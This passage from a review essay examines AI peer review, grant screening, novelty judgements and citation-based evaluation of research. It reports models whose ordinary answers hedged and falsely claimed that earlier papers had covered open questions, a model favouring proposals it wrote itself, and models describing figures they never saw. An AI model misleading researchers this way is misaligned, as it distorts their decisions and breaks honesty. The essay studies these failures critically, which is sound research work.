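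Better feedback could still keep some valuable papers from being rejected. A reviewer who makes a third as many false claims should be less likely to reject a paper because of a misreading. This wouldn't have helped word2vec much, though, because a more thorough reviewer might only have found more problems with its comparison table.

### Mixed results from journals

Two other comparisons from 2026, both cited by King and Worthington, had opposite results. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews were AI-written. They rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

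The results of a larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), fall in between. In it, 45 scientists assessed each criticism in reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could consult each paper's code and the wider literature. The scientists judged that GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the best human review on nearly half of the papers, Gemini 3.0 Pro's on 32% and Claude Opus 4.5's on 30%. The models raised significant problems more often than the best human reviewer, but their criticisms were less often correct.

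That last finding conflicts with King and Worthington's, in which the AI reviews were more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any of the three models here, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also used different papers and different ways of checking claims, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to better models.

### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, has tried AI reviewing on live submissions. It received more than 30,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to handle them. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe adding one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

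The system ran OpenAI's GPT-5 through five stages, which examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. In further stages, it combined the findings into a draft, then criticised and revised it. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members could read them alongside at least two human reviews when deciding which papers would advance to the second round.

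Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating one AI or human review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantages were in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising issues the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents also thought that AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor problems and to contain technical errors. Among the committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

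The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and likely impact. One author said the system sometimes undervalued work that "deviates slightly from mainstream approaches". The comments were voluntary, and some of the people who wrote them were presumably unhappy about the reviews they had received. But the comments fit the results of a test in which Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers that AAAI had accepted the year before and counted how many the system found.

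| Type of planted error | Found by GPT-5 with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system was best at checking whether a paper was correct and worst at spotting errors about its significance. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of those errors by itself, so some that it found were missing from the final review. The test only measures whether the system notices flaws that someone has added. To recognise a valuable paper that reviewers dismissed, an evaluator has to notice a merit they overlooked, which this test doesn't cover.

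One design choice might work against unorthodox papers. The significance stage searched the web for related work, and its instructions limited it to peer-reviewed papers from leading venues. This is a sensible way to keep out unreliable sources, but it means the system judged a paper's novelty and importance against work that earlier reviewers had approved. A paper that built on a rejected idea would have been judged without some of its context.

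The pilot can't show whether the AI reviews changed which papers were accepted, because every paper received one and so there was no comparison group. The effect was probably small, since only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

### Screening grant proposals

AI has a more consequential role at the Spanish "la Caixa" Foundation, where it helps decide which grant proposals get a full review. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes the procedure. Language models score the proposals, and two human experts quickly review the lowest-scoring ones. If the model and both experts all judge a proposal weak, the foundation rejects it. All other proposals get three detailed expert reviews.

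This human check protects well against noise. Suppose the model and the two experts each have an independent 40% chance of judging a valuable proposal weak. The foundation would then reject it at this stage only 6% of the time (0.4³). But if the proposal is so unfashionable that each has a 90% chance of judging it weak, the foundation would reject it 73% of the time (0.9³). Experts may also be less likely to disagree with the model if they know it has already marked a proposal as weak.

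*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers of 4,000 social science proposals. Because human reviewers agree so little, a proposal that the model underrates has a decent chance of impressing at least one of two human reviewers.

AI screening may also replace something worse than expert review. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) reports that officers at public funding agencies in India must screen many proposals quickly and often rely on informal rules of thumb. An AI system only as good as an average expert might reject fewer valuable proposals than these officers do.

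A funder could find out what such screening misses by sending a random sample of the proposals it would have rejected to full review and funding a few of them. Without such a test, "la Caixa" can learn how often its experts overrule the model, but not how often all three are wrong.

### Inflated scores and missed errors

When automated evaluators give scores, they have often been too generous. In 2024, Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues had ChatGPT grade requests for time on the European Southern Observatory's telescopes (*Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals*). It gave higher marks than people did and tended to prefer proposals it had written.

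*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR. Most models gave higher scores than people did, especially to weak papers. On a ten-point scale, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, depending on the conference. But GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did, and its smaller version gave lower scores than people did at all three conferences. Developers therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

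Inflated scores alone do little harm, because adding two points to every paper's score leaves the ranking unchanged. A model that gives nearly every paper the same score is worse. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. When the models read only the text, they gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. An evaluator like this would rarely reject a valuable idea, but it would rarely reject a weak one either.

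The same two models found only 12% of the 145 errors Alharbi planted, or 22% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received. Newer systems have done better. The AAAI system found 64% of the errors planted in its test, and the best system in Litvak's test found 71 out of 100. The planted errors differed between studies, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

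Li, Xiong and colleagues also compared what the reviews criticised. Human reviewers complained about clarity much more often than nearly all the models did. The share of criticisms about clarity was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than for human reviewers. Less focus on clarity might help an important idea that its author has explained badly, because a human reviewer could lose patience with it. Many models also paid more attention than human reviewers to whether someone else could reproduce the work, which might hurt an early proposal that is too sketchy to reproduce.

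Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. A high machine score may therefore reflect an author's tricks more than the quality of the work.

### Papers that machines kept rejecting

The studies discussed so far compare reviews or average scores. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for individual papers that AI reviewers underrate. They simulated a conference with 100 human-written ICLR papers and 100 AI-written papers on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 played the reviewers, the meta-reviewer and the authors responding to reviews, and the conference accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10. An AI system then revised the rejected papers in response to the reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds in total.

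DeepSeek-R1 accepted 78% of the AI-written papers in the first round, compared with 49% of the human-written ones, even though the AI-written papers reported results that a model had predicted for experiments nobody had run. Li, Gu and colleagues then asked people to judge the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. The judges preferred the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33%.

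Part of the preference was for style. When a model rephrased 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, almost enough for acceptance. The same patterns appeared with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers. All of these models are now old, and it is unclear how far the newest ones share the preference. King and Worthington found that human reviews still lost after being put into an AI's style, but their check concerned the quality of reviews, so it can't settle whether models overrate papers written by AI.

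By the third round, the simulated conference had accepted every AI-written paper, but 5% of the human-written papers had still not been accepted after six rounds. Li, Gu and colleagues describe these as papers that human experts valued and AI reviewers systematically undervalued. If they are right, the AI reviewers created new false negatives.

The evidence for this is thin. The papers had received middling human scores of about 5 out of 10, and ICLR had accepted only one of them. Reviewers often disagree about whether to accept a paper, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. But these rejections persisted through five revisions, each meant to fix problems raised in the reviews, so they look more like a consistent tendency to reject these papers than like noise.

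The low-scoring human-written papers were disproportionately about biases, risks, limitations and attacks on AI systems. Human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more negative words. AI-written papers scored higher when theirs did, but those abstracts kept a positive tone even when they used many negative words. Li, Gu and colleagues conclude that negative framing lowers the models' scores more than the topic itself does. Their evidence is a correlation in a small sample, and papers with negative abstracts may have had other weaknesses.

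If the pattern is real, it would be bad for alignment research, where much of the most useful work explains why a method fails or a system is dangerous. The larger study by Li, Xiong and colleagues shows a slight sign of it, as AI safety and fairness was among the fields whose papers got less inflated or less consistent scores. A field with less inflated scores would lose out if a funder ranked all fields together. But the smaller inflation may only mean that the models judged these papers more accurately.

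Candour may hurt authors in another way. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite earlier research in which models were 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations that authors had already disclosed. An author who is open about the problems with an unorthodox idea could therefore be supplying the reasons for rejecting it.

### The author's institution

A machine could avoid the prejudice against low-status authors that Barber described, but only if the author's identity is hidden from it or doesn't affect its review. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. The study gave otherwise identical manuscripts invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby, and collected more than 400,000 responses.

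Papers from the less prestigious universities got quality scores about 1% lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. The reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, though this result is statistically fragile. The effect is small, but these were published papers that were far from rejection, and Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on borderline submissions. They also cite a test of nine models on machine learning papers that found a bias in the same direction.

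Alharbi, by contrast, found that affiliation made no difference to the scores from either of the two models tested. This is weak evidence that the models were fair, because they gave nearly every paper a 7, which left little room for bias to show. The low-prestige universities were also fictitious, so the models couldn't have learned a bias against them.

Hiding authors' identities from a machine is easier than hiding them from a person who knows everyone in the field, but removing names may not be enough. Howell and colleagues had to reword titles and abstracts because GPT-4o-mini could otherwise identify who wrote six of the ten papers. Its training data had apparently included drafts and news coverage of them. The model wouldn't recognise a newcomer's paper this way, so imperfect blinding may help established authors most.

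### What a rescued paper would look like

Comparisons of machine and human reviews can show that an AI writes better feedback than people, finds more errors or reaches similar decisions. None of these results shows that it can identify work that people wrongly rejected.

Before their simulation, for example, Li, Gu and colleagues ran their AI reviewers on 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. The AI reviewers' decisions matched the conference's 73.7% of the time. The other 26.3% would include any paper that the conference wrongly rejected and the AI accepted, along with every poor paper that the AI overrated.

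AAAI may have created the material for a better test. It has thousands of AI reviews written before the papers' later fate was known, by a model whose training data ended in September 2024, about a year before the reviews. In five or ten years, researchers could check whether the few rejected papers that turned out to matter had received more favourable AI reviews than the other rejected papers. The reviews contain no scores, so someone would have to rate how favourable each one was without knowing how the paper had fared.

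## Whether models recognise and reward new ideas

The most common complaint about AAAI's AI reviews was that they judged novelty and significance poorly. This could mean that a model failed to recognise an idea as new, recognised its novelty but didn't mention it in the review, or mentioned it and still scored the idea below a more familiar one. An evaluator can miss a valuable idea in any of these ways, and the remedies differ. For example, a better literature search won't help if the model already recognises that an idea is new and still gives it a low score.

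### Knowing that an idea is new

Current models are good at the factual task of judging whether anyone has already studied a question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from highly rated papers at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The papers came out after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the models' searches, so as far as the models could tell, no one had studied the questions. Six systems then judged, yes or no, whether anyone had studied each one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them unstudied.

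A system that called everything unstudied would score 100% on this test. Zyskind therefore added questions that published papers answer, and altered versions of them that apparently no paper answers. When both kinds counted equally, the six systems were right 89% to 99% of the time.

A filter built on such a model can still perform very badly. Many automated systems for generating research ideas use a novelty check to discard unoriginal ones. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing checks and one of their own, ClaimNov, on 380 proposals made by disguising published papers as new ideas. A check should reject a proposal if the original paper is in its pool of earlier work and accept it if the paper isn't.

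Liu and colleagues also collected 400 ideas that researchers later pursued. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 ideas from 30 recent papers, and another model looked for each idea's contributions in earlier and later literature. They kept ideas that had at least one contribution appear in papers published after March 2026 and none in the earlier papers. If a check rejects one of these ideas, that is close to a false negative.

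| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected after removing the original | Later-pursued ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si et al. | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

All five used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, so the large differences come mainly from the procedure around the model. ClaimNov splits a proposal into two or three claims, compares each with similar claims in earlier papers, and gives the judge the whole list. When Liu and colleagues changed the rule so that one already established central claim was enough for rejection, ClaimNov rejected 56.8% of the ideas that were later pursued, up from 1.5%. Most good research reuses something, so a filter that rejects proposals for any overlap will reject much of it.

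The low error rates may somewhat overstate Sonnet 4.6's accuracy, because it both wrote and judged the ideas. The checks also compared each idea with a fixed pool of at most 400 papers, which is much easier than searching the whole literature.

### Saying so

Zyskind also put the 40 open questions to the same systems as a researcher might, saying that a project was about to start and asking whether the question had already been studied. Two other models labelled whether each answer plainly said that the question was open.

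| System | Judged unstudied (yes or no) | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

The other answers mostly hedged, typically by admitting that the question was open but saying that earlier papers had answered most of it. One question was whether a model could predict what personal information someone will share from a handful of their past decisions. Sol's answer began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open," but its separate judgement was no.

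Some hedging is reasonable because researchers want to hear about closely related work, but these answers exaggerated how close it was. Of their 43 claims that a cited paper nearly or fully answered the question, 34 were wrong. The models themselves rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately.

The closest paper seems to cause much of the hedging. In another test, Zyskind replaced it with one that only shared the topic, and hedging fell from 61% to 33%. But when a question had been studied and the models had the paper that answered it, they plainly said it had been studied 88% to 100% of the time.

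More capable models hedged more. Across 22 models that read the same papers, capability correlated at 0.81 with the gap between what a model judged and what it stated plainly. Part of this correlation arises because some older models wrongly judged that open questions had already been studied, which left little or no gap. But the share of the 40 questions that models answered plainly also fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.75.

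Zyskind's remedy is to take the writing away from the model:

1. The model gives its yes-or-no judgement separately.
2. It checks each cited paper to see which parts of the question the paper covers.
3. A fixed template states the judgement, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered, then the other papers as related work.

This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Across all six systems, with the same papers supplied to each, the share rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to state their judgement first raised the share only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered. The template can't correct a wrong judgement, and Opus misjudged 15% of the questions in this version of the test.

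It is unclear how much harm the hedging does. Zyskind had other models read the answers and decide whether to pursue the project. They advised explaining what the project would add to earlier work 23% of the time after a plain answer and 84% of the time after any other answer. But they advised dropping the project in only one of 240 readings. A human reviewer looking for reasons to reject might be harsher.

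*Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared written reviews by eight models, mostly from 2024, with expert reviews of nearly 700 rejected ICLR papers. The models often praised novelty but rarely criticised a lack of it, whereas the experts did both. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) finds that human reviewers still criticise novelty more than newer models do. A reviewer like this will reject few new ideas for being unoriginal, but its praise is of little use for finding them.

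This seems to contradict Zyskind, whose models made new work sound old. The likely explanation is that the reviewing models relied on the authors' account of what was new, while Zyskind's were given related papers. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It gave 19 models the novelty claims from the introductions of 1,684 papers at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology, and compared the models' assessments with those of the reviewers. GPT-4o based its favourable comments almost entirely on the authors' stated contributions. Human reviewers' comments followed those claims less closely than most models' did, presumably because reviewers drew on their own knowledge.

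The best model in this test made only 27% of the points about novelty that reviewers had made. Wu and colleagues also measured "correctness", but this compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments. A model could score perfectly even if it praised what reviewers criticised, as long as the proportions matched. SEA-S, a model trained on peer reviews, was more negative than the human reviewers, while GPT-4o made fewer negative comments. Most of the papers had been accepted, so the benchmark contains few ideas that experts dismissed.

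### Giving credit

An evaluator that ranks proposals has to turn what it knows into a score or a choice. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how stable those choices are. Much of the team works at Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, and Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* gives the number of ideas in each of their three sets:

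- 154 ideas from accepted ICLR 2026 papers, rated in the top tenth of their area, where most reviewers praised the originality and none disputed it
- 145 ideas from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, where most reviewers disputed the originality and none praised it
- 154 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote after being told only the research area

The researchers assumed that the generated ideas were less novel than the praised ones. An expert compared 30 pairs, mostly ones the best judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time.

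Six models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5–4.6 generations judged either which of two ideas was more novel or whether a single idea was novel enough for a top conference. In one version of the paired test, the instructions said that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not. Without that sentence, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Ties counted as wrong answers, so some of these changes may be from a correct choice to no preference. Still, two sensible ways of asking the same question shouldn't give different results for most pairs.

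With the same change, GPT-5.4 lost only about 7 points on pairs of human ideas, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 21. A developer who had compared the two models on human papers would therefore have wrongly picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier judge of generated ideas.

Searching the literature helped less than one might expect. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, scored 11 points below Opus 4.6, at ten times the cost. Sternlicht and colleagues also looked at ten cases where related papers turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge first agreed with reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After reading a paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Most citation-based measures count unusual combinations as novelty, so a judge that dismisses ideas for this reason could miss new ones.

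Telling judges to be more generous to combinations doesn't help either. When the researchers removed a warning against crediting trivial or incremental contributions, every judge did worse on pairs that included a generated idea.

Models can identify much of what is new in an idea but still give it a poor numerical grade for novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduced RINoBench, a test containing 1,381 ideas with reviewers' novelty grades from 1 to 5. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) found that six leading models mostly gave grades of 3 or 4. The best model scored 17.1 out of 100 on a measure that weights all five grades equally, on which random grades would average at most about 20. Yet the models' written justifications included 61% to 70% of the novel aspects that reviewers mentioned.

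Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models contain information that their grades don't reflect. To use that information, they trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from an open-weight model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. This beat the best alternative method by 22% on average, but the highest score was only 25.2. The models may detect the same features as reviewers but not weight them as reviewers do.

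Zyskind offers clearer evidence that a model can contain information it doesn't use in grading. The test used 40 studied questions and 40 altered versions that were still open, and the models didn't receive the papers that answered the studied ones. The models' estimates of whether a question had been studied separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, but their novelty grades did so with an AUC of only 0.52, close to chance. Apparently the models recalled the missing papers when asked about prior work but not when asked for a grade.

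### When the judge resembles the author

As models start to propose research, an evaluator will often judge ideas from a model much like itself. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that models' ideas cover a narrower range than human ones. For each of 11,683 published papers, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight closely related earlier works and had each model propose a new idea. Another model sorted all the ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

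Connecting separate bodies of work was the motivation for 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, compared with 12% of the human ones. Chen and colleagues measured the spread across categories with normalised entropy:

- *H* = −(Σ *p* log *p*) / log 7

Here *p* is the share of ideas in each category. *H* is 1 if all seven categories are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into the same one. Human motivations scored 0.93, about what six equally common categories would give. The models scored 0.55 to 0.76, equivalent to about three or four categories.

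Given the same earlier papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also produced ideas closer to each other than to the human idea. When the two models reasoned for longer, an even larger share of their ideas connected existing work. People replaced a component of an existing approach in 9% of their ideas, compared with 1% for the two models.

The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because any single researcher would also look narrow next to thousands of authors. But one model may advise thousands of researchers, so its narrowness matters more than one person's.

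A judge that finds the same reasoning natural as the model proposing an idea may overrate familiar syntheses and underrate proposals that replace an accepted assumption. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a preference of this kind. They compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions reconstructed from real papers on the same background. In 50 comparisons, two experts chose the real paper's question as less obvious 78% and 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question 82% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 52% of the time, with ties in most of the rest.

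Neither judge came from GPT-5.5's developer, so using another company's model may not remove the preference. However, the comparison favoured GPT-5.5 by using the best of its five attempts at each question, and the experts agreed with each other only 60% of the time. None of these studies directly tested whether a model that generates a narrow range of ideas also favours a narrow range when judging. It would be easy to check whether a model scores human ideas lower when they belong to categories it rarely uses in its own.

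### From new to valuable

Even if models could recognise every new idea, that would do little to identify the good ones. Zyskind made up some questions by combining real technical terms into nonsense, and the models correctly judged nearly all of them unstudied. The more plausible a new question was, the more often the models' ordinary answers implied that earlier work had covered at least part of it. This happened for 1% of the nonsense questions, 7% of the far-fetched ones and 19% of the plausible ones.

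Novelty is a weak sign of value among published papers, since the vast majority of the papers that Wang and colleagues classed as highly novel never reached the top 1% by citations. An evaluator that identified highly novel papers perfectly would still need another way to tell which were valuable.

Most of these benchmarks also rely on reviewers to decide what counts as new, and reviewers often disagree. In Afzal, Nakov and colleagues' *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025), two reviewers of the same ICLR paper reached matching conclusions about its novelty 62.8% of the time. Sternlicht and colleagues avoided such disputes by keeping only papers whose reviewers didn't contradict each other. This doesn't remove errors that reviewers share, so a judge could lose marks for recognising originality that all of a paper's reviewers had missed.

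Boudreau and colleagues found that human reviewers also tend to give very novel proposals low scores. A benchmark that requires both high ratings and praise for originality therefore probably leaves out some of the most unusual work.

Liu and colleagues' set of ideas that later papers pursued is better suited to finding false negatives, because its labels come from those papers instead of reviewers' opinions. But a later paper shows only that somebody thought part of the idea was worth pursuing, and the set would leave out any idea that everyone kept dismissing.

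## Machine scores set against later impact

Most tests of novelty treat reviewers' judgments as the right answers. Several studies have instead compared machine scores with citations and other later outcomes, and some have trained evaluators to predict those outcomes.

### People and models against the same outcomes

In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) gathered human review scores for about 28,000 papers from 2017 to 2023, most of them submitted to ICLR or NeurIPS. Nine open-weight models then scored the full texts. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the reviewers' (below 0.16) and were far too high, especially for the papers that reviewers had rated lowest.

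For a smaller set of papers, Akella and colleagues also had citation counts and disruption scores. On these papers, the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, predicted citations slightly better than people did.

| | Human reviewers | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Correlation with the disruption index | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| AUC for papers in the top 1% of their field by citations | 0.573 | 0.600 |

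The model was better at spotting highly cited papers but gave lower scores to disruptive ones. These results are compatible because many highly cited papers improve an existing method, and later authors cite both the paper and the method. Such papers get low disruption scores, so a model that ranks them higher will do better on citations and worse on disruption. All of these relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and an AUC of 0.600 is only a little better than guessing.

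The figure of −0.21 is a reason for concern that models may penalise ground-breaking work, but it doesn't prove that they do. Long reference lists pull the disruption index towards zero, and Akella and colleagues suspect that models give higher scores for clear writing, fashionable topics and broad coverage of the literature. A model that simply gave higher scores to papers with long reference lists would therefore appear to penalise disruption.

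The AUC comparison was unfair to the human reviewers because the test set left out the papers they had correctly rated low. It contained hits they had rated highly, hits they had missed, and other papers they had rated highly.

Suppose, for example, that reviewers rate papers only as high or low, and that ties count as half. If they rate 50 of 100 hits and 100 of 1,000 other papers high, their AUC is 0.70. Removing the 900 other papers they rated low would reduce it to 0.25, with no change in their judgement. The actual selection didn't depend on the models' scores, so it didn't lower the models' AUC in this way. The 0.027 lead of gpt-oss-120b is therefore no evidence that it judged papers better than the reviewers did.

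The sample was probably small too. When Akella and colleagues reran gpt-oss-120b on this dataset with stricter scoring instructions, they could compare the old and new scores for only 339 papers. In a sample that size, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.05, so the difference between 0.14 and 0.21 may mean little.

The most interesting papers in the dataset are the highly cited ones that reviewers had underrated. Akella and colleagues report results only for the whole set, so it is unclear whether the models rated these papers any higher than the reviewers did.

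### Models that may know the answer

The models in this comparison were newer than the papers they scored, so their training data may have included praise for a paper or hundreds of later papers that cite it. Such hindsight leakage makes an evaluator look better at forecasting than it is.

Shen (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, tested 17 models' recall of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, using multiple-choice questions such as who wrote a paper or where it appeared. The models' recall of a paper correlated with its citation count at 0.15. The relationship between human review scores and citations was about as strong in the study by Akella and colleagues, which used different papers.

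Shen's result doesn't show that models use these memories when they score a manuscript. But gpt-oss-120b's lead over human reviewers was small enough that memory could explain it.

Leakage is a particular problem for testing whether a model can recognise dismissed ideas, because the best-known examples have since become famous. Any current model would presumably rate the word2vec paper highly, because its training data includes a decade of praise for it. Testing a model only on papers published after its training data ends avoids this, but those papers have not had time to gain late recognition.

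### Papers that redirected later research

A paper can collect many citations without changing what anyone works on. Huang's study of ICLR submissions, which found almost no correlation between review scores and later influence, tried four ways of measuring whether a paper had redirected research:

- the disruption index
- node2vec, an algorithm that places papers on a map of the citation network, here used to measure the distance between a paper's references and the papers that cite it
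- the Embedding Disruptiveness Measure (EDM), which also uses a map but takes account of which paper cites which
- a rating from 0 to 10 by gpt-4o-mini, which saw only the title and abstract

EDM gives each paper two lists of numbers, **p** for the work it came from and **f** for the work that followed. The score depends on the angle between them:

- Δ = 1 − (**f** · **p**) / (|**f**| |**p**|)

Δ is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A high Δ means the later work has moved away from the earlier work.

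Huang checked how well each measure picked out the 2% of papers that other ICLR papers cited most. EDM had an AUC of 0.83, the disruption index 0.60, node2vec 0.49 and gpt-4o-mini 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

This result provides little evidence about whether a machine can judge papers at review time. EDM uses later citations, which don't exist when reviewers decide, and the list of top papers comes from the same citation network. An AUC of 0.83 therefore means that two summaries of the same network largely match. Only gpt-4o-mini's rating could have been available to a conference during review.

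The comparison is an odd test even of gpt-4o-mini, because the model's instructions distinguished disruption from citation count, and Huang then compared its ratings with citation counts. Older papers have also had longer to collect citations. When Huang used citations per year instead, the correlation with gpt-4o-mini's ratings was 0.016, so the ratings were probably unrelated to citations rather than systematically wrong.

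Four other models rated a sample of 2,000 papers, and the five models' ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.60. Different models evidently tend to rate the same papers as disruptive from their abstracts.

One category in the study is close to ideas that the consensus dismissed. Huang calls a paper "recognition-misaligned" if its EDM score is in the top tenth and reviewers either scored it well below the acceptance threshold or disagreed sharply about it. ICLR rejected 83.7% of the 1,119 papers in this group. Huang doesn't report gpt-4o-mini's ratings for them separately, which would have tested more directly whether a model can identify what reviewers miss.

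It is doubtful that these papers are hidden gems. ICLR had rejected about 61% of the papers with an EDM score, so even a tenth of those papers chosen at random would include many with low review scores. Papers in this group were also the least likely to be cited outside AI, whereas most of the sleeping beauties that Ke and colleagues studied owed their recognition to other disciplines.

EDM is also unstable. Rankings from three runs that differed only in their random starting point had an average correlation of 0.55. This much noise wouldn't hide a real link with review scores, because a true correlation of 0.2 would still appear as about 0.15 (0.2 × √0.55). But rankings from two versions of the software had a slightly negative correlation, between −0.10 and −0.18. If two versions disagree this much, at least one is mostly noise at the level of individual papers and would show little correlation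 with review scores or anything else.

The near-zero correlation with review scores is therefore weaker evidence against reviewers than it first appears. The correlation also covers only accepted papers, whose review scores are all fairly high. But rejected papers had almost the same average EDM score as accepted ones (0.762 and 0.760), so this restriction probably doesn't fully explain the low correlation.

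The reviewers look better when judged by ordinary citations. Rejected papers that had come within half a point of the typical accepted score had a median of 9 citations, compared with 5 for the other rejected papers. These figures exclude the 71% of the 24,900 rejected submissions that Huang could not find elsewhere.

### How the choice of outcome changes the result

The best evaluator can depend on what it has to predict. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested five ways of having a model judge papers, such as scoring each one alone or scoring five together. For 126 papers with known citations, it ranked the methods separately by how well they matched review scores, citations and ICLR's decisions. The three rankings differed, and no method came first in all of them.

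Scoring papers in groups of five seemed to provide some information about later citations that the human scores did not. With 126 papers this could easily be luck, but the change would take a developer little effort to try.

Machine scores can also be tested against patent citations, because patents sometimes cite a neglected paper before scientists notice it. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) tested three scores on biotechnology papers. One identified 89% of the papers in the top third by patent citations. Another was more selective, and the papers it rated highly were 10.6 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to have a high impact.

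All three also gave fairly high scores to some papers that patents rarely cite, and the study warns against treating the scores as precise forecasts for individual papers. The scores could help a funder shortlist 100 papers to read, but not choose a single one to back.

### Training on citations

Developers can also train a model on later outcomes instead of only testing it on them. Tong and colleagues trained models to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts. They define a paper's impact as

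- *I*(*p*) = lim (*N* → ∞) Σ E[*c*ₜ(*p*)], summed from *t* = 1 to *N*

where *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations that paper *p* receives in year *t*, and E means the expected value. The sum may be infinite, so they compare two papers by the difference between their running totals as *N* grows. By this definition, a paper that everyone ignores for fifty years still wins if it eventually overtakes the other and stays ahead.

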